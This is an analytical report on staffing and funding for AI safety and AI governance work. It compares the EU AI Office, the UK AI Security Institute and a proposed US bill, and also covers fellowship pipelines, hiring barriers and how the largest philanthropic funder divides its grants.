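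The EU office has fewer specialists in advanced AI than AISI. Virkkunen said that most of the 40 or so people in its safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That suggests between 20 and 40 technical people, compared with more than 100 at AISI. Others at the EU office may also have technical training, since it recruited 27 "technology specialists" in two rounds in 2024.

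Whether the shortage matters depends on how much of the work the office has to do itself. Legal powers can partly make up for a small staff. When the office requests safety test results, the company's own engineers have to produce them, and the Act already requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate those models. The panel of outside experts can also help. But the office's staff still have to know which tests to ask for and notice when a company's answers are incomplete.

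Transformer counted well over 100 responsibilities for the office, including guidelines, codes of practice and help for national regulators. Amendments agreed in May 2026 added the supervision of AI products whose maker also built the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and of AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. Seventy-one people is not many for this work, especially as the two units also handle complaints from the public and reports from whistleblowers.

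National authorities are responsible for most other AI systems, and they can also demand documents and impose fines. Member states had to designate these authorities by August 2025. Marcelin found that by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries. The amendments have given the authorities more time by postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or August 2028. Their staff will eventually be a large part of Europe's governance capacity, but McAleese's tables do not include them.

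### The House bill for the US centre

The US centre has fewer staff than AISI and weaker powers than the EU office. It tests models under voluntary agreements, and neither companies nor other agencies have to act on the results. The US government as a whole has strong powers over AI companies, and in 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre seems to have tested the technology days before Anthropic took it offline, but Transformer reports that the centre's findings had little influence on the decision, which the president's senior advisers mainly shaped.

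The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would give the centre a permanent basis in law. At present an administration could close the centre or change its tasks without asking Congress. The Republican congressman Jay Obernolte introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 18 June, and the House Science Committee approved it a week later by 29 votes to none.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is twice the 2026 appropriation but less than the $27 million in the president's request, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Obernolte called the amount insufficient and proposed raising it to $100 million. He also proposed removing a cap on the number of top technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew both amendments because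 nobody yet knew the right figures. The committee's chairman promised to work on the funding later.

The bill would not require companies to submit their models for testing or act on the results. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought it would let the centre do roughly what it already does, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". The bill would also commission a study of whether the centre should have more authority and whether it should leave NIST. A more ambitious draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have the centre license private auditors and require the largest developers to hire one, though the developers would not have to follow the auditor's advice.

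The bill gained another co-sponsor in July, but PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, still listed no vote by the full House in late August.

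## How many people training programmes send into each kind of work

Many people enter both fields through fellowships, which usually last about three months and pair newcomers with a mentor. The late April 2026 review of hiring evidence forecast that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships in 2026. The reviewer also found roughly 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships, and guessed that the number of people who finish them each year is in the mid-hundreds. If the number is 500, four or five people finish a research fellowship for every one who finishes a governance fellowship. McAleese's 2025 count has only about six technical people for every five non-technical ones, so the fellowships lean much further towards technical work than the existing workforce does.

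### How good the fellowship numbers are

The reviewer did not list the programmes behind the 2,000 to 2,500 figure, and called the governance figure a best guess. A fuller study of fellowships was supposed to follow soon, but it does not appear to have been published.

The research figure of 2,000 is surprisingly high. MATS, one of the best-known full-time programmes, takes about 120 fellows at a time and moved to three cohorts a year in 2026, which would give about 360 annually. Reaching 2,000 would take nearly six programmes of that size. Pivotal, a smaller fellowship, had 38 places in 2025.

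The total may include part-time programmes, which can take many more people. SPAR, which is online and unpaid, accepted about 300 people in one round. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* puts the chance of acceptance at about 20 per cent for someone who applies to several SPAR projects, compared with about 5 per cent for MATS. A student who does a SPAR project alongside a degree is probably further from a job than a full-time fellow, so counting the two equally would exaggerate the flow of people into technical work.

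Some research fellows also work on governance. The reviewer usually took "research" to mean technical research, but warned that some sources may include legal and policy research. The Astra Fellowship, for example, offers AI safety research projects and a separate governance stream, which Constellation describes in *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream*.

The table uses MATS's summer 2026 figures, from *How many applicants made it to each stage*, to give a rough idea of how large the governance share might be at a mixed programme. Applicants could choose more than one track, so some are counted in more than one row.

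| Track | Applicants who chose it | Offers to those applicants | Share offered a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and Strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Technical Governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Compute Infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2% |
| All applicants | 2,203 | 126 | 5.7% |

Of the 126 people with offers, between 20 and 37 (16 to 29 per cent) had chosen at least one of the two governance tracks, depending on how many chose both. Many of them must also have been open to technical work, because only 19 offers went to people who had not chosen the empirical track. The figures do not show which kind of project each person did.

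If a sixth of the 2,250 research fellows work on governance, 375 of them should be counted as governance rather than technical. The ratio of technical to governance people would then fall to just under four to one if the reviewer's governance estimate, in the mid-hundreds, already includes them, and to about two to one if it doesn't.

### What the flow would do to the two fields

The next table adds one year's fellows (2,250 technical and 500 governance) to McAleese's 2025 totals. This assumes that nobody leaves and nobody enters by any other route.

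| Technical fellows who find a job in the field | Governance fellows who do | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs | Technical per non-technical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 604 | 489 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 10% | 829 | 539 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 20% | 1,054 | 589 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 36% | 829 | 669 | 1.2 |

If similar shares of governance and technical fellows found jobs in their fields, technical research would pull well ahead of governance within a year. The ratio between the two fields would stay the same only if governance fellows were about 3.6 times as likely as technical fellows to find such a job.

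### Where fellows go afterwards

For *Where Do AI Safety Fellows Go*, Chris Clay collected the largest public dataset on what happens to fellows by reviewing 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships. Clay chose fellowships that could lead directly to a job. The percentages in the table are the shares of fellows who also did another fellowship.

| Programme | Main focus | Profiles | Any other fellowship | One before | One after |
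|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Mostly technical | 218 | 21% | 15% | 7% |
| GovAI | Governance | 118 | 20% | 13% | 10% |
| ERA | Both | 84 | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Pivotal | Both | 67 | 25% | 12% | 15% |
| Talos | Governance | 62 | 32% | 18% | 19% |
| Apart | Technical | 52 | 21% | 12% | 17% |
| PIBBS | Technical | 31 | 26% | 16% | 10% |
| Tarbell | Journalism | 21 | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| IAPS | Governance | 12 | 33% | 33% | 0% |
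| All | | 647 | 21% | 12% | 11% |

(The rows add up to 665 because some people attended more than one of the nine.)

Clay estimated that the profiles cover between a third and a half of all alumni. If so, the nine programmes have had roughly 1,300 to 1,950 participants in total, fewer people than the reviewer expected to finish research fellowships in 2026 alone. Either the number of places has grown extremely fast or the reviewer defined fellowships much more broadly.

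The mix in Clay's data is also more even than four or five to one, at 1.6 to one. MATS, Apart and PIBBS have 301 profiles between them, and GovAI, Talos and IAPS have 192. This is weak evidence about the field as a whole, since Clay called the choice of programmes somewhat arbitrary. The data leaves out Horizon, which places people in policy jobs in Washington, and technical programmes such as LASR and Anthropic's fellowship.

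#### People who do several fellowships

One in five people in the dataset had done more than one fellowship, so adding up cohort sizes counts some people more than once. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists one person who had already completed two technical fellowships, LASR and MATS. A commenter on Clay's post reported that about 10 per cent of each MATS cohort had done MATS before.

Governance fellows move between programmes at least as often as technical fellows do. Clay found 13 people who had moved directly between GovAI and ERA, and the same number between MATS and SPAR, although MATS has nearly twice as many profiles as GovAI. Nine people had moved between GovAI and IAPS, and seven between GovAI and Talos. Nine had moved between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA, a technical training course. The technical counts are probably too low, since Clay thinks people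 often leave less competitive programmes off their profiles.

Counting people more than once if they did several fellowships narrows the gap between the governance and technical totals only slightly. At the three governance programmes, 25 per cent of fellows had done another fellowship, compared with 21 per cent at the three technical ones. Counting each person once would therefore reduce both totals, and the governance total slightly more.

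Clay thought it inefficient that 11 per cent of fellows went on to another programme. The commenter with the MATS figures was less worried and compared them to students who do several internships before graduating. Some people may need six months instead of three to change careers.

#### How many stay in the field

Clay found that around 80 per cent of fellowship alumni were working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. Separately, Clay estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5 per cent, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams.

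The 80 per cent figure is rough. Clay produced it quickly, using AI tools and personal judgement, and had no formal definition of working in AI safety. The dataset also includes people who were still on a fellowship. People who left the field may be less likely to mention a fellowship on LinkedIn, which would make retention look better than it is. A commenter pointed out that MATS claimed 446 alumni in *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, while Clay found 218. If none of the alumni missing from the whole dataset had stayed in the field, the true share would be 27 to 40 per cent. That is an extreme assumption, particularly as some senior people may have dropped an old fellowship from their profiles.

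MATS also reports that about 80 per cent of its earlier alumni work in AI safety. Its 2025 alumni survey gives a higher figure, but the survey was voluntary, and MATS (2026) warns that respondents were more engaged and successful than average. Combining the cohorts in MATS's results puts 95 per cent of respondents at AI safety organisations and 81 per cent at leading AI companies. These categories must overlap heavily, so the survey reveals little about who took which kind of job.

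None of these sources gives separate retention rates for governance and technical fellows, which are the most important data for this comparison. They also do not show how many people would have entered the field without a fellowship, a question Clay was looking for collaborators to work on.

### More fellows than jobs

If 80 per cent of the 2,750 people who finish a fellowship in 2026 stay in the field, that will be 2,200 people, twice the number McAleese counted in the whole field. That retention rate can hold for all of them only if the field is growing far faster than before.

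Recent growth suggests far fewer openings. At the growth rates from 2022 to 2025, the organisations McAleese counts would add about 100 to 130 technical and 90 to 170 non-technical people in a year. There would then be roughly 15 to 25 research fellows for each additional technical job, and three to six governance fellows for each additional governance job.

The real odds are better than this for both groups, because organisations also hire to replace people who leave, and many technical fellows go to university departments or company teams that McAleese's list covers poorly. Hiring may also have sped up since 2025. But if the gap between the groups is close to this estimate, governance fellows could well be about 3.6 times as likely as technical fellows to find a job in their field, and the many technical fellows would mostly be competing for the same posts.

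Job advertisements are also much more evenly divided between research and policy than fellowships are. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Żurek, 2026) counts the skills listed for AI safety and security jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. Research skills appeared in 1,571 postings and policy skills in 890, with 414 listing both. If those 414 are counted only as policy postings, there are 1.3 research postings for every policy posting, close to McAleese's ratio of staff. Adding postings for software engineers to the research group raises the ratio to 1.7.

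These figures are a rough guide to hiring. One posting can cover several jobs, and many jobs, especially senior ones, are never listed on the board. Żurek also relied on the skills that 80,000 Hours attached to each job. A policy job at an AI company counts the same as one at a regulator. Still, the imbalance in job postings would have to be about three times as large to match the imbalance in fellowships.

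*AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers* (Clay, 2025) argues that most programmes prepare people for research and prepare them poorly for other jobs. Some of this criticism also applies to governance, because several governance fellowships consist mainly of a research project.

### The size of governance programmes

GovAI's summer and winter fellowships give people three months for a governance research project and accept both people starting their careers and established professionals new to the field, according to GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up*. GovAI has since added a full-time, three-month fellowship in Washington, which had 13 fellows in autumn 2025 and 17 in summer 2026.

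The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, lists 28 people in its *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, ten of them senior fellows. Talos, which focuses on European policy, and Horizon, in Washington, put more emphasis on placing their fellows in jobs than on research.

If 15 to 20 governance programmes each ran one cohort of 15 to 28 people, they would train about 225 to 560 people a year. The reviewer's guess of mid-hundreds is therefore plausible, though the total could be higher if some programmes run two cohorts a year.

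MATS is much larger than any governance cohort with published numbers. It made 126 offers for summer 2026, nearly three times the combined size of GovAI's Washington cohort that summer and the IAPS cohort. It has grown quickly since winter 2024–25, when it accepted 77 people, according to *MATS mentor selection*. Governance and strategy was then one of five tracks. MATS's *Policy and Governance* now lists seven, including one for policy and governance and another for strategy and forecasting. Although governance takes a modest share of MATS's places, the 20 to 37 people who chose a governance track and received an offer in summer 2026 are comparable in number to the whole IAPS cohort.

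### Fellows who already have a career

Fellowship numbers are a poor measure of new entrants to governance because some fellows already work in it. One senior fellow at IAPS leads national security partnerships at the UK AI Security Institute, and another fellow helped set up Australia's equivalent. At least five of the 28 fellows had already done fellowships at other AI safety or governance programmes, including MATS and GovAI.

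Nine of the ten senior fellows came from government, politics, the armed forces or international organisations. They include a retired US Army officer, a British diplomat and a former assistant director-general of UNESCO. They already have much of the government experience that employers struggle to find, so they may need only a short introduction to AI before they can do a governance job. Technical fellows who are still students usually need more preparation before they can do a technical job.

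Other experienced people try to enter without a fellowship. *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next* draws on interviews with seven people on the hiring side and 18 professionals trying to move into the field, whose backgrounds included policy, law and government. Two of the professionals, one from government and one from international policy, each had more than 25 years' experience and knew groups of colleagues considering the same move.

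However, people who want to move may not find a job. One organisation received 670 applications for one post, and interviewees said that some posts stayed empty for months despite hundreds of applicants. The interviews covered technology and operations as well as policy, so they do not show whether governance gains more from this route than technical research does.

Governments also recruit directly. Żurek found 386 postings at public institutions, 215 of them at the UK AI Security Institute. Policy skills appeared in 39 per cent of the UK institute's postings and in 75 per cent of those at other public bodies. Civil servants who transfer into these jobs add to governance staff, but fellowship totals don't count them.

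Training can also increase governance capacity without moving anyone into a new job. GovAI runs a part-time programme for people already working in Congress, the executive branch and think tanks. Three cohorts have finished it, and a fourth will finish in December 2026. A congressional aide who takes the course and stays in the same job probably won't appear in a count of people working at AI safety organisations.

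## Why people may enter governance work more slowly

Governance fellowships train fewer people than technical ones, and people in the field have suggested several reasons why newcomers may find governance harder to enter. Some jobs require a particular citizenship or degree, or living in a particular city. Other reasons concern how newcomers learn the work and how employers choose among them. Governance has still grown, and its headcount probably rose faster than that of technical research after 2022. Several of these obstacles also hold back technical research.

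### Cities, passports and security clearance

According to the April 2026 review of hiring evidence, people who work on US AI policy usually have to live in Washington or spend a lot of time there, and those who work on EU policy generally need to be in Brussels. Their knowledge is also local, so a lawyer who knows the EU's AI Act well can't easily start advising a congressional committee. Technical researchers also cluster in places such as London and the San Francisco Bay Area, but an interpretability method works the same way in every country. Nobody seems to have measured how many people turn down governance jobs because of the location.

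The evidence on citizenship is better. The EU AI Office can hire only EU citizens, who must also know two official EU languages (English counts as one). According to its *Careers* page, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and will sponsor their visas, but applicants for non-technical jobs must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for instance through Commonwealth citizenship or permanent residence in Britain. AISI can bring over an engineer from Brazil, but usually not a policy adviser. There may be exceptions, because its advertisement for a *Strategy & Delivery Adviser* lists the civil service rules but adds that AISI may be able to hire people of any nationality.

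Security clearance affects both governance and technical work. According to AISI's page, the lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest at least ten. AISI requires clearance for a technical job on its cyber security team, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, and asks for five years' residence. The need for clearance seems to depend more on how sensitive the subject is than on whether the work is technical.

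These restrictions all apply to public bodies, which employ about a sixth of the non-technical staff in McAleese's 2025 count, or about a third if the count uses AISI's own staff figures. Think tanks and campaign groups can hire anyone the immigration rules allow.

### Degrees and earlier experience

Some government jobs are closed to new graduates. The European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026), a July notice for legal officers at the EU AI Office, requires a law degree and two or three years' work in EU digital, competition or product safety law. Applicants also need hands-on experience of compliance checks, audits or investigations.

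The office asks less of its technical applicants. In 2024 it wanted a master's degree in a technical or other relevant subject and a year's experience. Its latest call, the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), describes ten kinds of technology specialist, from model testers to forecasters, without naming a degree subject or a minimum amount of experience for any. Applicants still need at least three years of university study, which the Commission requires of all contract staff at that grade.

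Outside government, the difference in formal requirements between governance and technical work mostly disappears. GovAI sets no formal requirements for its research fellowship, although it expects the best candidates to have a background in graduate study, research or a policy career (GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*). Technical programmes also vary, and PIBBS, for example, looks for people with doctorates. Even in government, AISI states in its advertisement for a strategy adviser that it is not looking for a particular CV. Formal requirements probably slow entry into legal and regulatory jobs, but they do little to explain any slower entry into other governance work.

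### Pay and slow hiring at the EU AI Office

In autumn 2025, Transformer attributed the EU AI Office's staffing difficulties to low pay, slow recruitment and pressure to balance staff nationalities.

Recent jobs at the EU's AI Office paid between $55,000 and $120,000, and EU staff pay very little tax. According to *The AI Office is hiring*, a guide for applicants from artificialintelligenceact.eu, a technology specialist with two years' experience who moved to Brussels with a partner in 2024 could expect about €4,180 a month after tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that almost any other sector would consider these good salaries. They are low only compared with what AI experts earn, which can easily exceed a million dollars a year at the top companies. This gap makes it hard for the office to hire engineers, but a lawyer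 or policy officer would give up much less by joining.

The British government let AISI, the usual counterexample, pay more and hire from abroad, but most of that freedom applies only to technical staff.

| | EU AI Office | AISI, technical | AISI, non-technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | EU citizens | Almost all nationalities | People who meet civil service rules |
| Advertised pay | $55,000–$120,000 | £65,000–£145,000 (about $88,000–$196,000) | £44,620–£52,090 (about $60,000–$70,000) |
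| Selection | Central database, possibly a multiple-choice test, interview | One or two skills tests, two to four interviews | Two to four interviews, sometimes a task |

(The AISI salaries come from one advertisement of each kind, converted at the exchange rate Transformer used.)

AISI adds a "technical talent allowance" to the civil service salary of its technical staff. At one level, the allowance raises total pay from a basic salary of £47,355 to between £85,000 and £95,000. The strategy adviser's salary is close to that basic figure, with no allowance mentioned, and is near the bottom of the EU range.

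Hiring speed follows the same pattern. *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), by the Civil Service Commission, describes how AISI asked the Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, for help in 2024 with recruiting leading AI specialists, who expect to start work about a week after applying. The Commission let AISI fill a small number of posts without the usual open competition, as long as it kept to agreed types of role and interviewed candidates thoroughly, and later expanded the arrangement. The argument for the exemption was that AISI needed AI and technical skills it could not find elsewhere in government.

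Applicants to the EU AI Office wait much longer. The office's first call for technology specialists closed on 27 March 2024. More than eight months later, the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024) said that recruitment from that call was still under way. The 2026 call closed on 8 September for jobs that will start at various points in 2027, so successful applicants could wait from four months to well over a year. The first contract lasts one year, and contracts cannot total more than six years. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited.

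Transformer reported that pressure for national balance had slowed hiring and shrunk the pool of candidates, but András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thought the pressure was an unspoken political preference with no firm rule behind it. The July 2026 notice fits his description. It encourages applications from 14 countries with too few people at the Commission, including Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, but reserves no posts for them and promises that hiring will be on merit.

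The office also can't create posts whenever it finds good people. The roughly 40 posts in the 2026 call depend on the EU budget, and the Commission may postpone or cancel them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times finding that limits on staff and money have hampered enforcement of the AI Act.

AISI's record suggests that ordinary civil service rules are a manageable obstacle to hiring. In August 2025, more of its staff worked outside its technical teams than in them, although it had much more freedom in hiring for the technical teams. Some of the staff outside those teams may have moved from elsewhere in government, where slow recruitment and modest pay are normal.

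### Learning how government works

Many of the skills governance employers want are hard to learn from outside. The employers MATS interviewed at the end of 2025 mentioned political timing, building relationships across party lines, and getting something through a bureaucracy, and they thought people learn these mainly on the job. If so, the number of newcomers depends partly on how many internships congressional offices and agencies offer, and AI safety funders can't easily add more.

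Technical research has a smaller version of this problem. At the leading AI companies, building a safety method into a working product means improving one kind of behaviour without making others worse. MATS concluded that nobody can study this work outside those companies, which mostly fill such jobs with engineers they already employ. But a student can learn to run a research experiment at home on a freely available model, make mistakes, and find out within days whether the idea worked. Of the proposed causes, this one probably separates the two fields most clearly, although the evidence comes from a small number of employers.

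The need to understand how government works affects people very differently depending on their career stage. A former ministerial adviser already has this knowledge and needs to learn about AI, which takes much less time than a career in government.

### Training built for researchers

Chris Clay argues, based partly on a count of programmes, that the training system is "over-optimised for researchers". Clay found more than 20 full-time fellowships in AI safety and governance, but only three were for people who did not want to do research. None of the three accepted more than 2 per cent of applicants.

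Clay thinks this does damage in three ways. People who are good at politics or management but only fairly good at research don't get in. Newcomers who see mostly research fellowships conclude that research is the way to be useful, so thousands apply for fellowships while few approach employers directly about other work. And employers treat a well-known fellowship as proof of commitment, which gives former researchers an advantage even for jobs that involve no research.

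The April 2026 review found far more governance fellowships than the three Clay counted, probably because Clay classes programmes such as GovAI and IAPS as primarily research. Such programmes may produce more people who can write a policy paper than people who can get a policy adopted.

Clay spent about 30 hours on the question and rated most of the argument as medium confidence or lower. Readers objected most strongly to the claim about employers. One with long hiring experience wrote that they could teach a researcher to manage people but could not teach a manager enough about the technology to set priorities, and Clay replied that this had changed their mind. The reader's point applies better to running a technical team than to a job in Congress, which depends more on knowing how government works.

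Programmes have begun to adapt. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* offers fellows three months to work on projects other than traditional research. Some of the summer 2026 projects came from AISI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

University recruitment also favours technical research over governance. According to the April review, the students who organise AI safety groups usually study computer science or a related subject, most of them want to be researchers, and technical jobs tend to pay better. MATS's applicants for summer 2026 also leaned towards technical work, though a programme known for technical research would attract such people anyway. Governance organisations therefore have to find lawyers and political scientists elsewhere.

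### Testing a beginner's judgement

A technical employer can give a beginner a coding task and see whether the program runs. Policy judgement is harder to test, because the success of a memo or proposal may have little to do with its quality. One AI governance grantmaker told the April reviewer that feedback in policy work is so weak and slow that even experienced advocates disagree about which of their efforts helped.

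Employers test technical and governance applicants differently. AISI gives technical applicants one or two skills assessments, such as a take-home coding test, but relies mostly on interviews for everyone else. In its 2026 selection, MATS scored empirical applicants on research skills and technical execution. For the governance tracks, it replaced technical execution with analytical communication and also considered how relevant applicants' research was to policy (MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?*). About 82 people took a policy writing test, and about 394 took a test of research judgement (MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships*).

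However, the technical tests may be less informative than they look. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* compared coding test scores with later results in three cohorts. The scores predicted selection fairly well. A randomly chosen successful applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70 to 78 per cent of the time. But among those admitted, the scores had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of their work. All the application information combined explained 8 to 34 per cent of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort.

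The correlation is weak partly because mentors rated only people who got in, most of whom presumably had good scores, and correlations are harder to detect among similar people. Still, the results suggest that a coding test mainly gives technical employers a quick and defensible way to shorten a list of applicants. Governance employers have no equally convenient test, and may compensate by relying more on experience and personal references.

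Governments have tested policy beginners on a large scale before. One professional trying to move into AI safety cited the former US Presidential Management Fellowship, which gave graduates of any subject a single national assessment. By that person's account, it tested whether they could write, analyse a problem, recommend a solution and communicate well. Those who passed could apply to any federal agency and spend two paid years finding out whether the work suited them.

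### Why employers choose few juniors

Passing a test is rarely enough to get hired, according to the MATS interviews. Organisations have few senior researchers, and each can supervise only a small number of juniors well, so employers look for people who can work almost alone from the start. They can also tolerate few mistakes, so they put most trust in having worked with a candidate or in a strong recommendation from a colleague whose standards they know. Several employers found even a three-month fellowship too short to show whether someone could work independently.

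This evidence is mainly about technical research, because few of the interviews concerned governance. A policy institute with a dozen staff could easily have the same shortage of supervisors, but a shortage that slowed both fields could not explain a difference between them. The reliance on recommendations may be worse for governance, because a civil servant's referees are other civil servants, whom an AI safety organisation has probably never heard of.

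Technical research may also become harder to enter. Employers told MATS that within two to five years they expect to need fewer juniors for routine technical work, as AI does more of it, and more people with strategic judgement and interpersonal skills. This change would not make governance work any easier to enter.

### Many applicants and some empty places

The April review found that most governance fellowships had plenty of applicants, which suggests that the field does not simply lack interested people. At least a few fellowships still accepted fewer people than they had room for. The reviewer thought this might mean that too few applicants met the basic requirements, but also found that many fellowships in general leave places empty, so governance may not be unusual in this.

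MATS's figures for summer 2026 show where governance applicants dropped out. MATS scored all applications centrally, then mentors reviewed the applicants who passed and ranked the ones they wanted.

| Track | Applicants who reached the mentors | Of those, ranked by a mentor | Of those, offered a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 638 (38%) | 147 (23%) | 107 (73%) |
| Theory | 229 (33%) | 75 (33%) | 36 (48%) |
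| Policy and Strategy | 201 (45%) | 30 (15%) | 17 (57%) |
| Technical Governance | 157 (42%) | 25 (16%) | 20 (80%) |

Governance applicants to MATS were more likely than empirical applicants to reach the mentors, but less likely to be ranked once they did. Either the mentors had higher standards than the central scoring, or there were too few governance mentors for all the good applicants. Thirteen Policy and Strategy applicants were ranked but got no offer, which suggests that a shortage of places was at least part of the problem. The comparison is loose because MATS scored the governance tracks differently and the tracks overlap.

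Experienced people also report trouble. One of the 18 professionals interviewed about trying to enter AI safety went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven of the interviewees eventually felt unable to keep trying. Nine did not know what employers were looking for, and five people on the hiring side described questions that tested familiarity with the AI safety community more than professional skill. In a comment on the interviews, someone with over 20 years in public health, mostly in government, said several people had told them that former officials are too rigid for AI work. Some employers, however, say they can't find people with government experience.

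The employers also complained that some applicants could not discuss the experience listed on their CVs, and that at one organisation people with impressive careers in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials. Most of the professionals came through an earlier article about hiring problems, which probably attracted people who had experienced them. Many also wanted jobs outside governance.

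### Telling the explanations apart

These accounts fit at least three explanations, which call for different remedies. More training would help if there are too few suitable applicants, but if there are too few jobs, it would only increase competition for them. If employers are rejecting people who could do the work, the cheapest remedy is to change how they select applicants.

| Explanation | What the data would show |
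|---|---|
| Too few suitable applicants | Employers often find nobody they would be happy to hire, even after raising the pay |
| Too few jobs | Employers find several people they would be happy to hire and can take only one |
| Poor selection | Rejected applicants later do as well as those who were hired, or separate assessors disagree about the same people |

The reasons may differ by seniority. For beginners, the evidence points mostly to a shortage of jobs and supervisors, since programmes reject so many applicants and growth in the field creates few openings. For senior posts, there may be a shortage of people who know both AI and government, and also a habit of overlooking those who know only government.

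In Clay's data from *Where Do AI Safety Fellows Go*, 12.5 per cent of fellows at the three governance programmes went on to another fellowship, compared with 9 per cent at the three technical ones. This could mean that governance fellows had more trouble finding work, but it is weak evidence because the difference is about seven people.

Employers could answer much of the question by recording, for every governance vacancy, how many finalists they would have been happy to hire, how long the post stayed open and why any offers fell through. Learning whether employers choose well would take longer, because someone would have to follow the rejected applicants for a year or two. A fellowship with empty places could run a better test by admitting a random selection of the applicants who just missed the cut and comparing their later careers with those of the rest of that group.

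## Money for governance work and the lobbying it faces

Training more people for governance work would not help much without money to employ them. Most philanthropic money for both governance and technical safety comes through one funder, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It advises wealthy donors, chiefly Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 table of eleven funders, Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, nearly three quarters of the total.

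### How the largest funder divides its grants

Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published a clean split between technical safety and governance for any year since 2020. The nearest substitute is its 2025 giving by team. The technical safety team gave $157 million, according to the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), and the governance and policy team gave over $140 million, according to a job advert, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*. Technical research got about 53 per cent of the two teams' money, close to its 55 per cent share of the people in McAleese's 2025 count.

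Growth is harder to compare because there is no governance figure to match the technical team's giving, which more than tripled from $46 million in 2024. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives totals for AI of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, but does not make clear whether they include governance. If they do, funding for everything outside technical safety grew 59 per cent, from $122 million to $194 million. If governance also had the same share of that remainder in both years, it received about $88 million in 2024, nearly twice as much as technical research. On these assumptions, funding for technical research caught up with funding for governance during 2025.

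| Year | Technical safety | Governance and policy | All AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $62m, without evaluations (outside count) | – | – |
| 2023 | $43m, without evaluations (outside count) | – | – |
| 2024 | $40m–$50m | – | $168m |
| 2025 | $157m | Over $140m | $351m |
| 2026 | – | – | Over $1bn expected |

(The range for 2024 reflects three statements by the funder, which put the technical total at $40 million, $46 million and roughly $50 million.)

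The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*. Someone outside Open Philanthropy produced it in 2024 by spending a few hours sorting the organisation's public grant records, mostly by grant name. This count put technical funding for 2024 at $28 million, 68 per cent of it for evaluations, which test what models can do. Without evaluations, technical funding was on course to fall to $11 million that year.

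The fall in technical funding was probably less steep than it looks. A reader of *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* pointed out that much of the money for training technical researchers comes from a separate capacity-building budget. The grant records also leave out most money from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. If technical funding did shrink in 2023, it shrank while new governance organisations were forming fastest, which may partly explain why governance's share of headcount grew.

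Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists 37 grants made at least partly for governance up to 2020, including 17 that year. It classes 22 of the 37 as more than 90 per cent governance and 11 as less than 35 per cent. These shares were the funder's own rough estimates and played no official part in its budgeting.

The 2025 totals for the two teams don't separate the fields cleanly either. The governance team pays for some evaluations and for research on verifying compliance. It also supports METR and Apollo Research, according to Coefficient Giving's *Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Safety Framework Development and Implementation*. Some of the $140 million therefore paid for work that the headcounts treat as technical research.

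### Why the balance moved

In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025), the funder's chief executive says technical spending was low in 2024 because the organisation had failed to hire a senior outsider to run the programme and had been disappointed by the results of its earlier technical grants. He concluded that it had spent too slowly. As models improved, researchers could test long-predicted dangers on real systems, so technical grants became more attractive.

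Making AI policy seemed to be getting harder at the same time. California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, and a series of US Senate forums led to no meaningful legislation that year.

Governance grants can also do harm by succeeding, a risk the funder met less often in technical work. A strict national law, for example, could push AI development towards countries with lower safety standards. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* includes a calculation of how much this matters. A $1 million grant with a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and no effect otherwise, has an expected value of 40 units. If the grant also has a 20 per cent chance of causing 100 units of harm, its expected value falls to 20. A funder that reasons this way will reject some governance proposals that look as promising as the technical ones it accepts.

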